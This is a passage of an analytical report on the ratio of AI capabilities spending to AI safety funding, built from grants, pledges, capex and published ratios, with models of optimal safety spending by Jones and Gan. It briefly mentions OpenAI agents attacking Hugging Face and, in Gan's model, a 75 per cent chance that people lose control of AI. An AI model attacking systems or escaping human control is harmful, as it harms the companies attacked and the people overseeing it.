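Grants approved late in the year cause the largest errors. Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood Research about $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Counting commitments assigns the full amount to 2025, although Redwood could have spent very little of it by December. The grant probably helped pay for work in 2026, including the six days Redwood's chief scientist spent at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging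 Face.

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, announced in July 2026, has no published term. If the whole grant is counted in 2026, it makes up 16 per cent of the $1 billion that Manifund expects from the funder that year. If the money is spread evenly over two years from July, only $40 million belongs in 2026, and if it is spread over five years, $16 million. Counting the whole grant in 2026 would also affect the comparison with 2027. If Coefficient Giving repeated all its other grants that year but made no new one to Resolution, its total would fall by 16 per cent, even though Resolution might be spending more than before.

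Jan Beckers's €50 million commitment comes to roughly $8 million a year if he spreads it over seven years and $19 million a year if he spreads it over three. He made it on 14 September 2026, with 30 per cent of the year left, so spending at an even pace would total only $2.4 million to $5.6 million that year. Manifund's figure of about $10 million is reasonable for a full year but probably too high for 2026.

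### Gifts priced by the giver

In October 2026, Nvidia committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Dividing by five gives $50 million a year, more than half of AISI's annual budget. But Nvidia set that value itself, and there are at least three defensible prices for the computing.

Nvidia could value a gift of computing at the price it charges customers, what the computing costs it to provide, or what the researchers would have paid for the same computing elsewhere. If providing the computing costs Nvidia a quarter of the price it charges, a gift priced at $250 million costs the company $62.5 million. Researchers might also value the gift at less than $250 million, because they would probably have spent some of that amount on salaries if they had received it in cash. The price they would have paid elsewhere is the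 best one for a safety total, since it measures how much money the gift saves them.

Computing also tends to get cheaper. Suppose Nvidia provides the same amount of computing each year for five years, worth $50 million in the first year, and its market price falls by 30 per cent a year. The computing is then worth $50 million, $35 million, $24.5 million, $17.2 million and $12 million in successive years, or about $139 million in total. An estimator who knows how many chips or hours of use Nvidia has promised can check the valuation against cloud prices. If the estimator has only a dollar figure, the best option is to put the gift on a separate line and name Nvidia as the source of the price.

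Some gifts mix cash and services. Mercor, which sells AI training data, has committed $5 million to safety research, but this covers the time of experts from its own platform as well as researchers' hours and conference costs. Only the cash part can be compared directly with a foundation grant.

Coefficient Giving invests in some AI safety and biosecurity companies and by default donates its shares in them to the Against Malaria Foundation. The cash it pays an AI safety company can count as safety funding in the year of the investment, but the donated shares, whose value is uncertain, are a gift to global health and don't belong in the safety total.

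The table applies the rules to the four commitments, in millions of dollars. The start dates for FAR.AI and Resolution are assumptions, as is Resolution's term.

| Commitment | Whole amount | Period | Share for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving to FAR.AI | 28.7 | 3 years from July 2025 | 9.6 |
| Jan Beckers | 56.5 | 3–7 years from September 2026 | 2.4–5.6 |
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution | 160 | 2–5 years from July 2026 | 16–40 |
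| Nvidia's computing, at its own valuation | 250 | 5 years from October 2026 | 11 |

The three commitments from 2026 would add $466.5 million to that year if booked at once. Spread over time, all four together add between $39 million and $66 million.

### Stargate and OpenAI's computing plans

Capabilities announcements involve much larger sums. In January 2025, OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate, a company that would invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. They said they would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. Dividing the $500 billion evenly gives $125 billion a year, equal to 30 per cent of the four big cloud companies' capital spending in 2025.

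Actual spending started far more slowly. In July 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the new company hadn't yet completed a deal for a single data centre. That September, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced more sites and said that planned investment over three years now exceeded $400 billion of the $500 billion target. OpenAI also uses the Stargate name for projects outside the original company, so it isn't always clear which spending should count towards the target.

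Nobody publishes audited accounts for Stargate as a whole. OpenAI's $16.3 billion of spending on computing in 2025 is a useful comparison but doesn't directly measure Stargate spending, because it was mostly rent for machines that already existed, while Stargate's target is for construction. It is safest to leave the $500 billion out of any yearly total and count the spending only when it appears in the accounts of the companies that build the data centres.

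OpenAI's wider plans have also changed. In November 2025, Sam Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The two amounts cover different periods and probably different kinds of obligation, so the $800 billion difference between them may not be due to cancelled contracts.

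If the $600 billion covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, the average is $120 billion a year, but OpenAI has committed only about $50 billion for 2026. For the five years to total $600 billion, spending would have to grow by about 45 per cent a year, to around $220 billion in 2030. An even split would therefore overstate spending in 2026 by about $70 billion and understate it in 2030 by about $100 billion.

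Reports of OpenAI's finances give a rough check on the plan. The company is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which relays The Information. Total spending is cash burn plus revenue, and expected revenue for 2026 is $35 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Presse* (2026). If customers pay on time, OpenAI will spend about $80 billion in 2026 on everything, including staff, which leaves room for $50 billion of computing. With planned revenue of $105 billion, the 2027 total would be $145 billion. To spend that much, OpenAI would have to triple its revenue or find the money elsewhere.

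Fundraising plans can shrink as well. OpenAI sought up to $30 billion from investors in autumn 2026. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that it raised $15 billion, while dpa-AFX describes a $20 billion round still under way. An estimate that used the original target would be $10 billion to $15 billion too high.

### Fortunes that donors have not yet given away

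The largest figures on the safety side are projections of what shareholders in AI companies will give. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. TNW reports that she assumed they would give away 10 per cent a year, or $37 billion. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has since used a similar figure of roughly $40 billion a year for all causes.

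The $370 billion is a stock of wealth, mostly in shares whose price can change quickly. The OpenAI Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $167 billion, because OpenAI's restructuring gave it a large stake in the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out that much of this wealth isn't cash available for grants. When OpenAI's valuation rose from $852 billion in March 2026 to $1.25 trillion in November, the value of a 26 per cent stake rose by more than $100 billion, none of which was spending on safety research.

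Owners also have to sell their shares or give them away before a charity can use the money. Anthropic has now listed on the stock market, which makes that easier, but OpenAI isn't expected to list until 2027. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, though the pledges aren't legally binding and have no yearly schedule. A donor can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants later. The transfer immediately counts as a gift for tax purposes, but a safety organisation may wait years for the money.

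The 10 per cent payout is the weakest part of the projection. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't a private foundation, so the rule doesn't apply to it. The $1 billion it approved in 2026 is 0.6 per cent of its assets at the end of 2025. At that rate, $370 billion would produce $2.2 billion a year. The Foundation is still hiring staff and its giving will probably rise, so the rate is likely to be higher in later years. Ransohoff notes that giving could approach $100 billion a year if valuations double and payout rates rise, which would take a payout of about 13.5 per cent of the doubled assets.

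Only part of each amount would go to AI safety. The $130 million of resilience grants is 13 per cent of the $1 billion the OpenAI Foundation approved. If every donor in Ransohoff's estimate gave that share to safety, the yearly total would be about $290 million at a payout of 0.6 per cent and $4.8 billion at 10 per cent.

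## Turning two totals into a ratio

A spending ratio is one year's capabilities spending divided by the same year's safety funding. The totals available for 2025 give ratios from 7:1 to 13,000:1, depending on which two an estimator picks.

### What has to match

The two totals should cover the same year, the same scope and the same kind of money.

Mixing years distorts the ratio because both totals are growing fast. Corporate investment in AI was $252.3 billion in 2024 and $581.7 billion in 2025. A common estimate of safety spending in 2024 is about $100 million, and the funders in Manifund's table gave about $566 million in 2025. Dividing 2025 investment by the 2024 safety figure gives about 5,800:1, while dividing 2024 investment by the 2025 safety figure gives about 450:1.

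It is easy to mix years by mistake because the figures come out at different times. Stanford published its investment total for 2025 on 13 April 2026, according to *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026), a web summary of the findings. Anyone who wanted a ratio for 2025 before then had to wait or use the investment total for 2024.

The ratio also depends on whether both totals cover the same geography. The 11 American safety organisations in the *State of AI Report 2025* had combined budgets of $133 million that year. Dividing worldwide corporate investment by that figure gives 4,400:1. Private investment in American companies, at $285.9 billion, is a closer match and gives 2,150:1. That input still needs checking, because the web summary gives the American total as $344 billion, which is private investment worldwide. Using it would raise the ratio to about 2,590:1.

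The hardest part of making the two totals comparable is matching the kind of money they count. Grants mostly pay for new work, while mergers and acquisitions don't. Leaving out mergers and acquisitions reduces the 2025 ratio from 1,030:1 to 650:1. It is worse to divide one year's spending by a total built up over many years. Dividing corporate investment in 2025 by the $3.5 billion of grants in Manifund's Trace database, which cover many years, gives only 166:1.

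### Ratios for 2024 and 2025

The table shows the ratios that the best-known totals produce, followed by three closer matches.

| Year | Capabilities figure | Safety figure | Ratio | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $252.3 billion, corporate investment | about $100 million, mostly research grants | 2,500:1 | Whole AI industry against a narrow count of safety |
| 2024 | $33.9 billion, private investment in generative AI | about $100 million, as above | 340:1 | Leaves out what large companies spend themselves |
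| 2025 | $581.7 billion, corporate investment | $566 million, eight funders | 1,030:1 | Includes acquisitions, and some grants for other causes |
| 2025 | $581.7 billion, corporate investment | $133 million, 11 American organisations | 4,400:1 | Worldwide total against part of one country's field |
| 2025 | $410 billion, capex of four companies | $566 million, eight funders | 720:1 | Only part of the capex is for AI |
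| 2025 | $344.7 billion, private investment in AI | $626 million, private investment in AI safety companies | 550:1 | Leaves out nonprofits, and relies on a market-research firm |
| 2025 | $11.4–12.0 billion, capability share of research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic | $121–726 million, the safety share | 16:1 to 99:1 | Assumes the safety share |
| July 2026 | 94% of Anthropic's research computing | 6% | 16:1 | One company in one week |

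The figure of about $100 million for 2024 is rounded from the $111.2 million in the January 2025 overview. Using the unrounded amount lowers the first ratio to about 2,270:1 and the second to about 305:1. The first ratio changes by more than 250, which is a good reason not to quote it as 2,523:1.

The private investment row compares more similar kinds of money than the rows above it, because investors on both sides buy shares and hope for a profit. New Market Pitch's total for safety companies grew by 70 per cent in 2025, from $369 million, and became more concentrated in a few large deals. Private investment in all AI companies grew faster, by 127.5 per cent according to AI to ROI (2026), a newsletter that summarises Stanford's report. The ratio therefore rose from 410:1 to 550:1. This ratio is rough because the two counts use different size thresholds and Stanford's also includes debt.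 It also excludes research that has no customers.

### Developers compared with themselves

The last two rows of the table come closest to comparing like with like, because both figures in each ratio cover research computing at the same companies. They also give by far the lowest ratios.

Anthropic's own measurement requires the fewest assumptions. A safety share of 6 per cent leaves 94 per cent for capabilities, a capabilities-to-safety ratio of about 16:1. For research that AI systems did on their own, the safety share was 12 per cent, which gives about 7:1. Both ratios would be lower if Anthropic counted evenly mixed work as safety.

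The 2025 row extends this to OpenAI, which hasn't published a comparable share. If safety's share is 6 per cent at both companies, the ratio is again 16:1, and if it is 1 per cent, the ratio is 99:1. Nothing published rules out a share below 1 per cent at OpenAI, so 99:1 isn't a firm upper limit.

Safety's share of staff is also small. Glass.ai estimated that safety staff made up 3.4 per cent of employees at four leading developers, or about one for every 28 other employees. Treating this as a ratio of capabilities staff to safety staff would overstate the gap, because the other employees include people in sales and administration.

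Someone could quote a ratio of 16:1 to make the imbalance look small, or 4,400:1 to make it look large. The 16:1 ratio describes how a developer divides one research resource. It leaves out the computing that serves customers, everything spent by companies that do no safety research, and the cost of data centres still under construction. The 4,400:1 ratio compares the world's AI deals with the budgets of a few nonprofits. The 16:1 ratio is much better evidence of how seriously a company takes safety research, but it doesn't measure how society as a whole divides its money.

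### How much each choice changes the result

The next table divides six capabilities figures for 2025 by three safety figures for about the same year. The $507 million figure is the more consistent count of private donors' spending. The $1.65 billion figure adds to it the highest estimates for government spending ($190 million) and the developers' own safety work ($957 million).

| Capabilities figure, 2025 | Safety: $133 million | Safety: $507 million | Safety: $1.65 billion |
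|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner's AI spending, $1.76 trillion | 13,200:1 | 3,470:1 | 1,060:1 |
| Corporate investment, $581.7 billion | 4,370:1 | 1,150:1 | 350:1 |
| Capex of four companies, $410 billion | 3,080:1 | 810:1 | 250:1 |
| Private investment, $344.7 billion | 2,590:1 | 680:1 | 210:1 |
| Private investment in generative AI, $170.9 billion | 1,290:1 | 340:1 | 100:1 |
| Research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic, $12.1 billion | 91:1 | 24:1 | 7:1 |

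The highest ratio is about 1,800 times the lowest. The choice of capabilities figure accounts for a factor of 145, and the choice of safety figure for a factor of 12. Several combinations are poor matches, including the ones that give the highest and lowest ratios. The highest, at the top left, compares a capabilities total that counts phones and consultants with the spending of 11 nonprofits. The lowest, at the bottom right, compares two companies' spending on computing with spending on safety work worldwide.

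Errors in a smaller funder's figure have little effect on the ratio by comparison. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts SFF's money for AI at between $28.2 million and $30.6 million, and counting only that part of SFF's funding raises the 1,030:1 ratio by about 1 per cent.

Most people seem to want to know how much the world spends on building and running AI for each dollar it spends on making AI safe. A better ratio for that question is AI-related capex divided by a safety total that includes company and government spending. The AI part of the four companies' capex in 2025 was roughly $246 billion to $349 billion. The matching safety total is $713 million using the lowest estimates of company and government spending, and $1.65 billion using the highest. Dividing the lowest capex by the highest safety total, and the highest capex by the lowest safety total, gives a range of 150:1 to 490:1.

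The true ratio could be higher, because the capex figure leaves out salaries and spending by all the other companies that build data centres. It is also more likely to be near the top of the range than the bottom, since the high safety total depends on the untested assumption that OpenAI gives safety the same share of computing as Anthropic does. Without the developers' own spending, the range would be 350:1 to 540:1.

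### The apparent fall between 2024 and 2025

The estimated ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending fell from 2,500:1 for 2024 to 1,030:1 for 2025, mostly because the estimators changed how they counted safety. The fall is therefore not good evidence that safety was catching up quickly.

Investment rose from $253 billion to 2.3 times that amount between the two years, which Tech Jack Solutions' *Stanford AI Index 2026* gives as a 130 per cent increase. The safety figure rose by a factor of 5.7, from about $100 million to $566 million. But the first safety figure comes mainly from research grants that were public in January 2025, while the second covers whole funds, which include money for other causes.

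Coefficient Giving's totals for its own AI commitments, which use one definition throughout, grew much more slowly, by a factor of 2.1. If the narrow count had grown at that rate, it would have reached $209 million in 2025, and the ratio would have risen from 2,500:1 to about 2,800:1. Dividing the wide count of $566 million by 2.1 gives about $271 million for 2024, and the ratio would also have risen slightly, from 930:1 to 1,030:1.

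Both calculations assume that other funders grew at the same rate as Coefficient Giving. In the consistent count, the funders with figures for both years gave about $240 million in 2024 and $452 million in 2025. The ratio of corporate investment to their giving rose from about 1,050:1 to 1,290:1.

The rise is small enough that a different choice of which safety spending to count can reverse it. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants grew from $46 million to $157 million, faster than investment did, so the ratio of investment to those grants fell from 5,500:1 to 3,700:1. Counting biosecurity in only one of the years can also distort the trend. Including Coefficient Giving's $65 million in biosecurity grants in 2025, but none in 2024, would make total safety spending appear to grow by a factor of 2.5 instead of 2.1.

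### 2026

Stanford won't publish investment data for 2026 until 2027, so capex is the best capabilities figure for now. The table compares Coefficient Giving's AI commitments with both investment and capex. It is useful for the trend, but its ratios are too high for the whole field because it covers only one funder.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI commitments | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion, expected |
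| Corporate investment | $253.0 billion | $581.7 billion | – |
| Capex of four companies | about $250 billion | $410 billion | $720–740 billion, planned |
| Corporate investment ÷ commitments | 1,510:1 | 1,660:1 | – |
| Capex ÷ commitments | 1,490:1 | 1,170:1 | 740:1 or less |

Whether the ratio rose or fell in 2025 depends on how capabilities spending is measured. Investment in AI companies more than doubled, so it grew faster than Coefficient Giving's commitments, but capex grew more slowly than those commitments, by about 64 per cent.

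The ratio should fall in 2026, because capex should grow by about 80 per cent while Coefficient Giving expects to nearly triple its commitments. Manifund's expected total of $1.85 billion for all 13 funders would put the ratio for the field at 390:1 to 400:1, down from 720:1 in 2025.

That fall depends mostly on money that funders haven't yet given. If Coefficient Giving gave $1 billion but everyone else gave only as much as in 2025, the safety total would be about $1.16 billion and the ratio about 630:1.

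The ratio also depends on counting multi-year grants in the year of approval. More than half of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for global catastrophic risks came in 2026. If recipients get half of each year's commitments in that year and half in the next, Coefficient Giving would have paid out about $260 million in 2025 and $676 million in 2026. Capex would be 1,580 times its payments in 2025 and about 1,080 times in 2026. The ratio still falls by about a third, but the 2026 figure is almost 50 per cent higher than the one based on commitments.

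The ratio can also fall while the gap in dollars grows. Between 2024 and 2025, capex rose by $160 billion and Coefficient Giving's commitments by $183 million. The ratio fell, but the difference between the two amounts grew by almost $160 billion, so the gap can accurately be described as shrinking or growing, depending on which measure is used.

### Ratios quoted in public

The best-known ratios come from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, or from people quoting him. In April 2026 Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said on the podcast Modern Wisdom that Russell had estimated a ratio of 2,000:1. Shortform's *#1079* (2026), a summary of the episode, describes this as $2,000 spent on making AI more powerful for every $1 spent on making it controllable, aligned or safe. The summary doesn't give the date of Russell's estimate, the year it covers or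 the spending he counted.

People also attribute a ratio of 10,000:1 to Russell. Neither figure seems to have a published calculation behind it, so they could differ because of new data or a different definition, or because they are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

Each ratio fits some pair of totals. Gartner's $988 billion of AI spending in 2024, divided by about $100 million of safety funding, gives 9,900:1. Corporate investment in 2024 divided by $126 million gives 2,000:1, and so does $1 trillion divided by $500 million. But these matches aren't evidence that Russell used those totals, because there are so many totals to choose from that some pair will fit almost any large round ratio.

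An estimator can check whether a ratio is still plausible by dividing a capabilities total by it and comparing the result with known safety funding. At 2,000:1, corporate investment in 2025 would imply safety funding of $291 million, but private donors alone gave about $507 million. The four companies' planned capex for 2026 would imply about $365 million, only slightly more than the $352 million Coefficient Giving committed in August alone. So 2,000:1 is too high for recent years unless the capabilities total includes something like Gartner's market or safety spending is defined very narrowly. At 10,000:1, even Gartner's total for 2025 would imply only $176 million for safety. Shortform also objects that the estimate may leave out indirect safety spending, such as internal audits and careful engineering.

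A ratio can also change meaning as people repeat it. Shortform, for example, claims in a heading that AI power grows 2,000 times faster than safety measures. The figures below the heading don't support this, because they compare amounts of money, not growth rates. Suppose capabilities spending rises from $200 billion to $300 billion while safety funding rises from $100 million to $200 million. The ratio starts at 2,000:1, but safety funding grows by 100 per cent and capabilities spending by 50 per cent. The amounts also don't measure how powerful or how safe the systems are.

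Globaia's *Faster Than Oversight*, an online collection of AI charts, handles the uncertainty better by giving a range of 200:1 to 1,200:1. It explains that the ratio depends on whether large technology companies' capex counts as AI spending and whether corporate safety teams count as safety spending, which are two of the choices that matter most. Several reasonable pairings for 2025 give a range close to this one. Dividing private investment by the widest safety total gives 210:1, and dividing corporate investment by private donors' giving gives 1,150:1.

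Globaia lists Stanford's AI Index, company filings and the deal database PitchBook among its sources. Adding capex from the filings to investment from the other two would count some money twice, but the source list doesn't show whether Globaia did this. Globaia's chart plots safety funding and capabilities investment on separate vertical axes with very different scales, so two lines at the same height can represent amounts hundreds of times apart.

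### The International AI Safety Report

The most official comparison, in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers only part of safety spending. More than 100 experts guided the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The comparison is in a chapter on societal resilience, defined there as the ability of societal systems to absorb, adapt to and recover from shocks and harms. Examples include screening orders for dangerous DNA, keeping offline backups and teaching people to recognise AI-generated content. Other chapters cover research on making the models themselves safer.

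They list several resilience commitments made since January 2025:

- the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge, for causes that include technical solutions to AI resilience
- $50 million from OpenAI for AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity
- $10 million from Anthropic for research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects
- up to £4 million in seed grants from the British AI Security Institute

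Bengio and colleagues call these investments small relative to overall AI investment. They don't calculate a ratio, but for comparison they cite $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024 and Stargate's pledge of $500 billion over four years.

The decision not to calculate a ratio was probably right. Without the OpenAI Foundation's pledge, the listed commitments total about $65 million, and dividing $33.9 billion by that gives 520:1. Including the whole pledge gives about 1.4:1, which would suggest that the world spends nearly as much on resilience as on generative AI. That second ratio is meaningless because the pledge can't be converted into a yearly figure for resilience, but a careless reader could calculate it from the published amounts.

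The years don't match either. The commitments date from 2025 or later, when private investment in generative AI was $170.9 billion by Stanford's newer count. Using that amount raises the ratio from 520:1 to about 2,600:1. Resilience funding is small under any reasonable treatment of the pledge. But the comparison leaves out most grants for technical research, so it isn't evidence about the ratio for AI safety as a whole.

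### A checklist for published ratios

1. Find both dollar amounts and redo the division. If the source gives only the ratio, treat it as an opinion about the order of magnitude.
2. Check that both amounts are for the same year. Mixing 2024 and 2025 can change the result by a factor of up to 13.
3. Ask what the capabilities figure buys. Phones, acquisitions and warehouses can all be in it.
4. See whether the safety figure includes companies and governments. Adding them to private donors' giving in 2025 could reduce the ratio by more than two thirds.
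5. Look for pledges and multi-year sums on either side, and spread them over their term or take them out.
6. If the claim is about a trend, make sure that both years use the same definitions, then try another capabilities measure to see whether the direction changes.
7. Follow a quoted ratio back to the person who calculated it, and check that it still describes money and not speed, staff or risk.

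## Whether the gap shows that safety is underfunded

The world spends hundreds of dollars on building and running AI for each dollar it spends on making AI safe, but that alone doesn't show that safety is underfunded. Showing that requires an estimate of how much safety spending would be enough. A ratio of 400:1 would be fine if all the useful safety research cost a few hundred million dollars a year, and even 2:1 could be too high if more research would clearly prevent a disaster.

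### What reducing the risk is worth

The economist Charles Jones tried to calculate the right amount to spend in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with the value of a statistical life, which American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they pay $10 million in total to prevent one expected death. Agencies use roughly that value.

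If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is 5 to 10 per cent of income a year. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending may remove only part of it.

Jones therefore models a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk, before a one-time catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The best split is the one at which another dollar brings the same benefit in either use:

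safety spending ÷ consumption = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life, $10 million, is divided by yearly consumption per person, $56,000, which gives about 180. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent. Jones puts question marks beside the elasticity and the risk because nobody has measured either.

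In the full model, the elasticity depends on how much people spend. The baseline assumes a 1 per cent risk, half of which spending can remove. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. With ten years to act, the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. This counts only people alive today. Also valuing one future population of the same size raises the share to 29.5 per cent.

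Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with risks between zero and 2 per cent and a wide range for the other assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in 33 per cent of the runs, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even 1 per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

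### A problem with the cost

The baseline result, spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years, can't be the best amount to spend, because the cost is four times the benefit. It would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but his equation appears to count only one year's cost for spending that lasts ten years. The table shows the size of the effect. The first three figures in the middle column are Jones's own, and the rest come from solving his equation with his other baseline assumptions.

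| Risk with no safety spending | Best share of GDP each year, Jones's equation | Best share with all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | about 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | about 40% | 15.8% |

With the full cost included, spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4 per cent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. The case for spending a large share of GDP still holds for someone who accepts those estimates, but not for someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent. The simulations use the same equation, so their 8.1 per cent average is probably too high as well.

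The same correction reduces the simple formula's share from 1.8 per cent to 0.18 per cent a year for ten years, or about $56 billion a year in the United States. That is 34 times the highest estimate of worldwide safety spending in 2025, $1.65 billion. The full model gives zero for the same 1 per cent risk because it discounts the value of life and assumes that spending is somewhat less effective. A modest change in the assumed effectiveness can therefore change the result from zero to tens of billions of dollars.

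### How little a small increase has to achieve

The case for a small increase needs much weaker assumptions. Doubling the $1.65 billion would cost about $5 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is worth paying if it lowers each American's risk of death by 1 in 2 million. If the initial risk is 1 per cent, the extra money has to reduce it by only one part in 20,000.

This doesn't prove the money would achieve even that much, since some research might fail and some might speed up dangerous capabilities. But the disagreement is then about whether extra safety work has any useful effect, and supporters of more funding don't have to defend spending a tenth of GDP.

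The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) makes a far stronger claim ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). It takes Jones's range as 1 to 8 per cent of GDP, converts it to between $290 billion and $1.5 trillion, and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times the roughly $100 million that the world spent in 2024. The upper figure is wrong, because $1.5 trillion is only about 5 per cent of GDP. The multiple also depends on a narrow count of safety spending, and 1 per cent of GDP is about 190 times the $1.65 billion for 2025.

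A commenter on the post objected that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, while Jones values a life at 2,000 times that. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was addressing governments, which routinely use the higher value for their own citizens. The objection is serious for a donor who could give to either global health or AI safety. To match those charities, doubling safety spending would have to cut a 1 per cent risk to Americans by about a tenth. If the same risk threatens all 8 billion people, a cut of one part in 240 is enough.

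### A third of research budgets

Some leading AI researchers propose a fixed share instead. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

The researchers reason that developers can't solve the main safety problems simply by training bigger models. For example, more capable systems can be better at producing false but convincing answers, and tests can miss a dangerous ability that appears in a slightly different setting. They argue that such problems need dedicated work and have received little, citing estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety.

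These arguments support spending more, but they don't show that the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. Bengio and colleagues give no calculation for the figure, so it is best read as expert judgement. Publication counts are also weak evidence of how companies divide their research. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an essay that compares companies by what they publish, pointed out that leading developers rarely publish research that improves their best models. Safety could therefore make up a much larger share of a company's papers than of its work.

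The proposal would require a large increase in safety spending. A third of what OpenAI and Anthropic spent on research computing in 2025 is about $4 billion, eight times what private donors gave to AI safety that year. A third of the American government's core AI research budget is about $790 million. Safety's 6 per cent share of Anthropic's research computing would have to rise more than fivefold. The comparison is imperfect because the proposal covers more than Anthropic counted, including work on bias and on defences against misuse.

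The companies' later joint commitments fall far short of the proposal. Gan notes that the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 covers monitoring, internal controls and outside auditors, but does not specify how much computing should go to safety research. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks.

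### Where the computing could come from

A developer that gives more computing to safety has to take it from something else. Gan models whether it should come from customers or from capability research. In the starting case, capability research gets 50 per cent of a developer's computing, safety research 5 per cent and customers 45 per cent. In that case, AI advances over 18 months from automating programming to outperforming top experts, and people have a 75 per cent chance of permanently losing control of it.

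Safety research lowers that chance, but with diminishing returns. Half of what researchers learn needs no dedicated computing, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Doubling the share from 5 to 10 per cent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. A regulator looks for the safest split that reduces customers' services over the 18 months by no more than 11.5 per cent and delays no stage of progress by more than a year.

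Raising safety's share of computing to 14.8 per cent throughout, with all of the increase taken from serving customers, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. Using more of the safety computing early works better, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later danger. The best such plan starts with more than a third of all computing in safety, gradually lowers the share to 5 per cent, and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 51 per cent. If the chance is 25 per cent to begin with, the same plan cuts it to 14 per cent.

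The constant share of 14.8 per cent is about 23 per cent of the computing that goes to capabilities and safety research. The 23 per cent is well above Anthropic's 6 per cent but below the third that Bengio and Hinton want. It depends on how much service the regulator lets customers lose, so it isn't an independent estimate of the right share.

Whether the computing for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability research depends on how much of the computing customers could use once capability research ends. If they could use more than 63.5 per cent, it should come from customers, because slowing capability research would delay the day when they get that computing. Below that level, it is better to take it from capability research.

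The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64 per cent of computing. In that case, capability research should give up the computing however much customers can use. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73 per cent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to purposes other than serving paying customers, and from this Gan concludes that capability research should give up the computing. But the 73 per cent also includes free users and Anthropic's internal use, so the research share could be below 64 per cent.

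Gan assumed that safety research works, so the model can't show that it does. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and set the effectiveness of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk to 40 per cent. The model has only one developer and represents rivals by a deadline. Gan also assumed that regulation doesn't change how much computing power companies buy, and measured customers' losses with an index that has no dollar value. Gan tested only certain kinds of plan and didn't compare them with other forms of regulation.

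### Research costs less than data centres

Capabilities spending is so large partly because data centres are expensive, while much safety research needs mainly people. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* describes the view that researchers can do much or most of the important safety work with theory or with old, small models such as GPT-2. If that is right, there is no reason to expect the two totals to be similar. At $600,000 a person, employing all 1,100 people counted in the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* would cost $660 million a year. Doubling the field would bring that to $1.3 billion, and the four big cloud companies' 2025 capex would still be more than 300 times as much.

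This is a good reason not to use the ratio as a target, but a weaker reason to think that safety has enough money, because some important work needs advanced systems. Researchers can't find out whether a frontier model has a hidden dangerous ability by studying GPT-2. OpenAI's former Superalignment team reportedly struggled to get enough computing, and even within its research computing, Anthropic allocated about 16 times as much to capabilities as to safety.

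### Companies' own reasons to make AI safe

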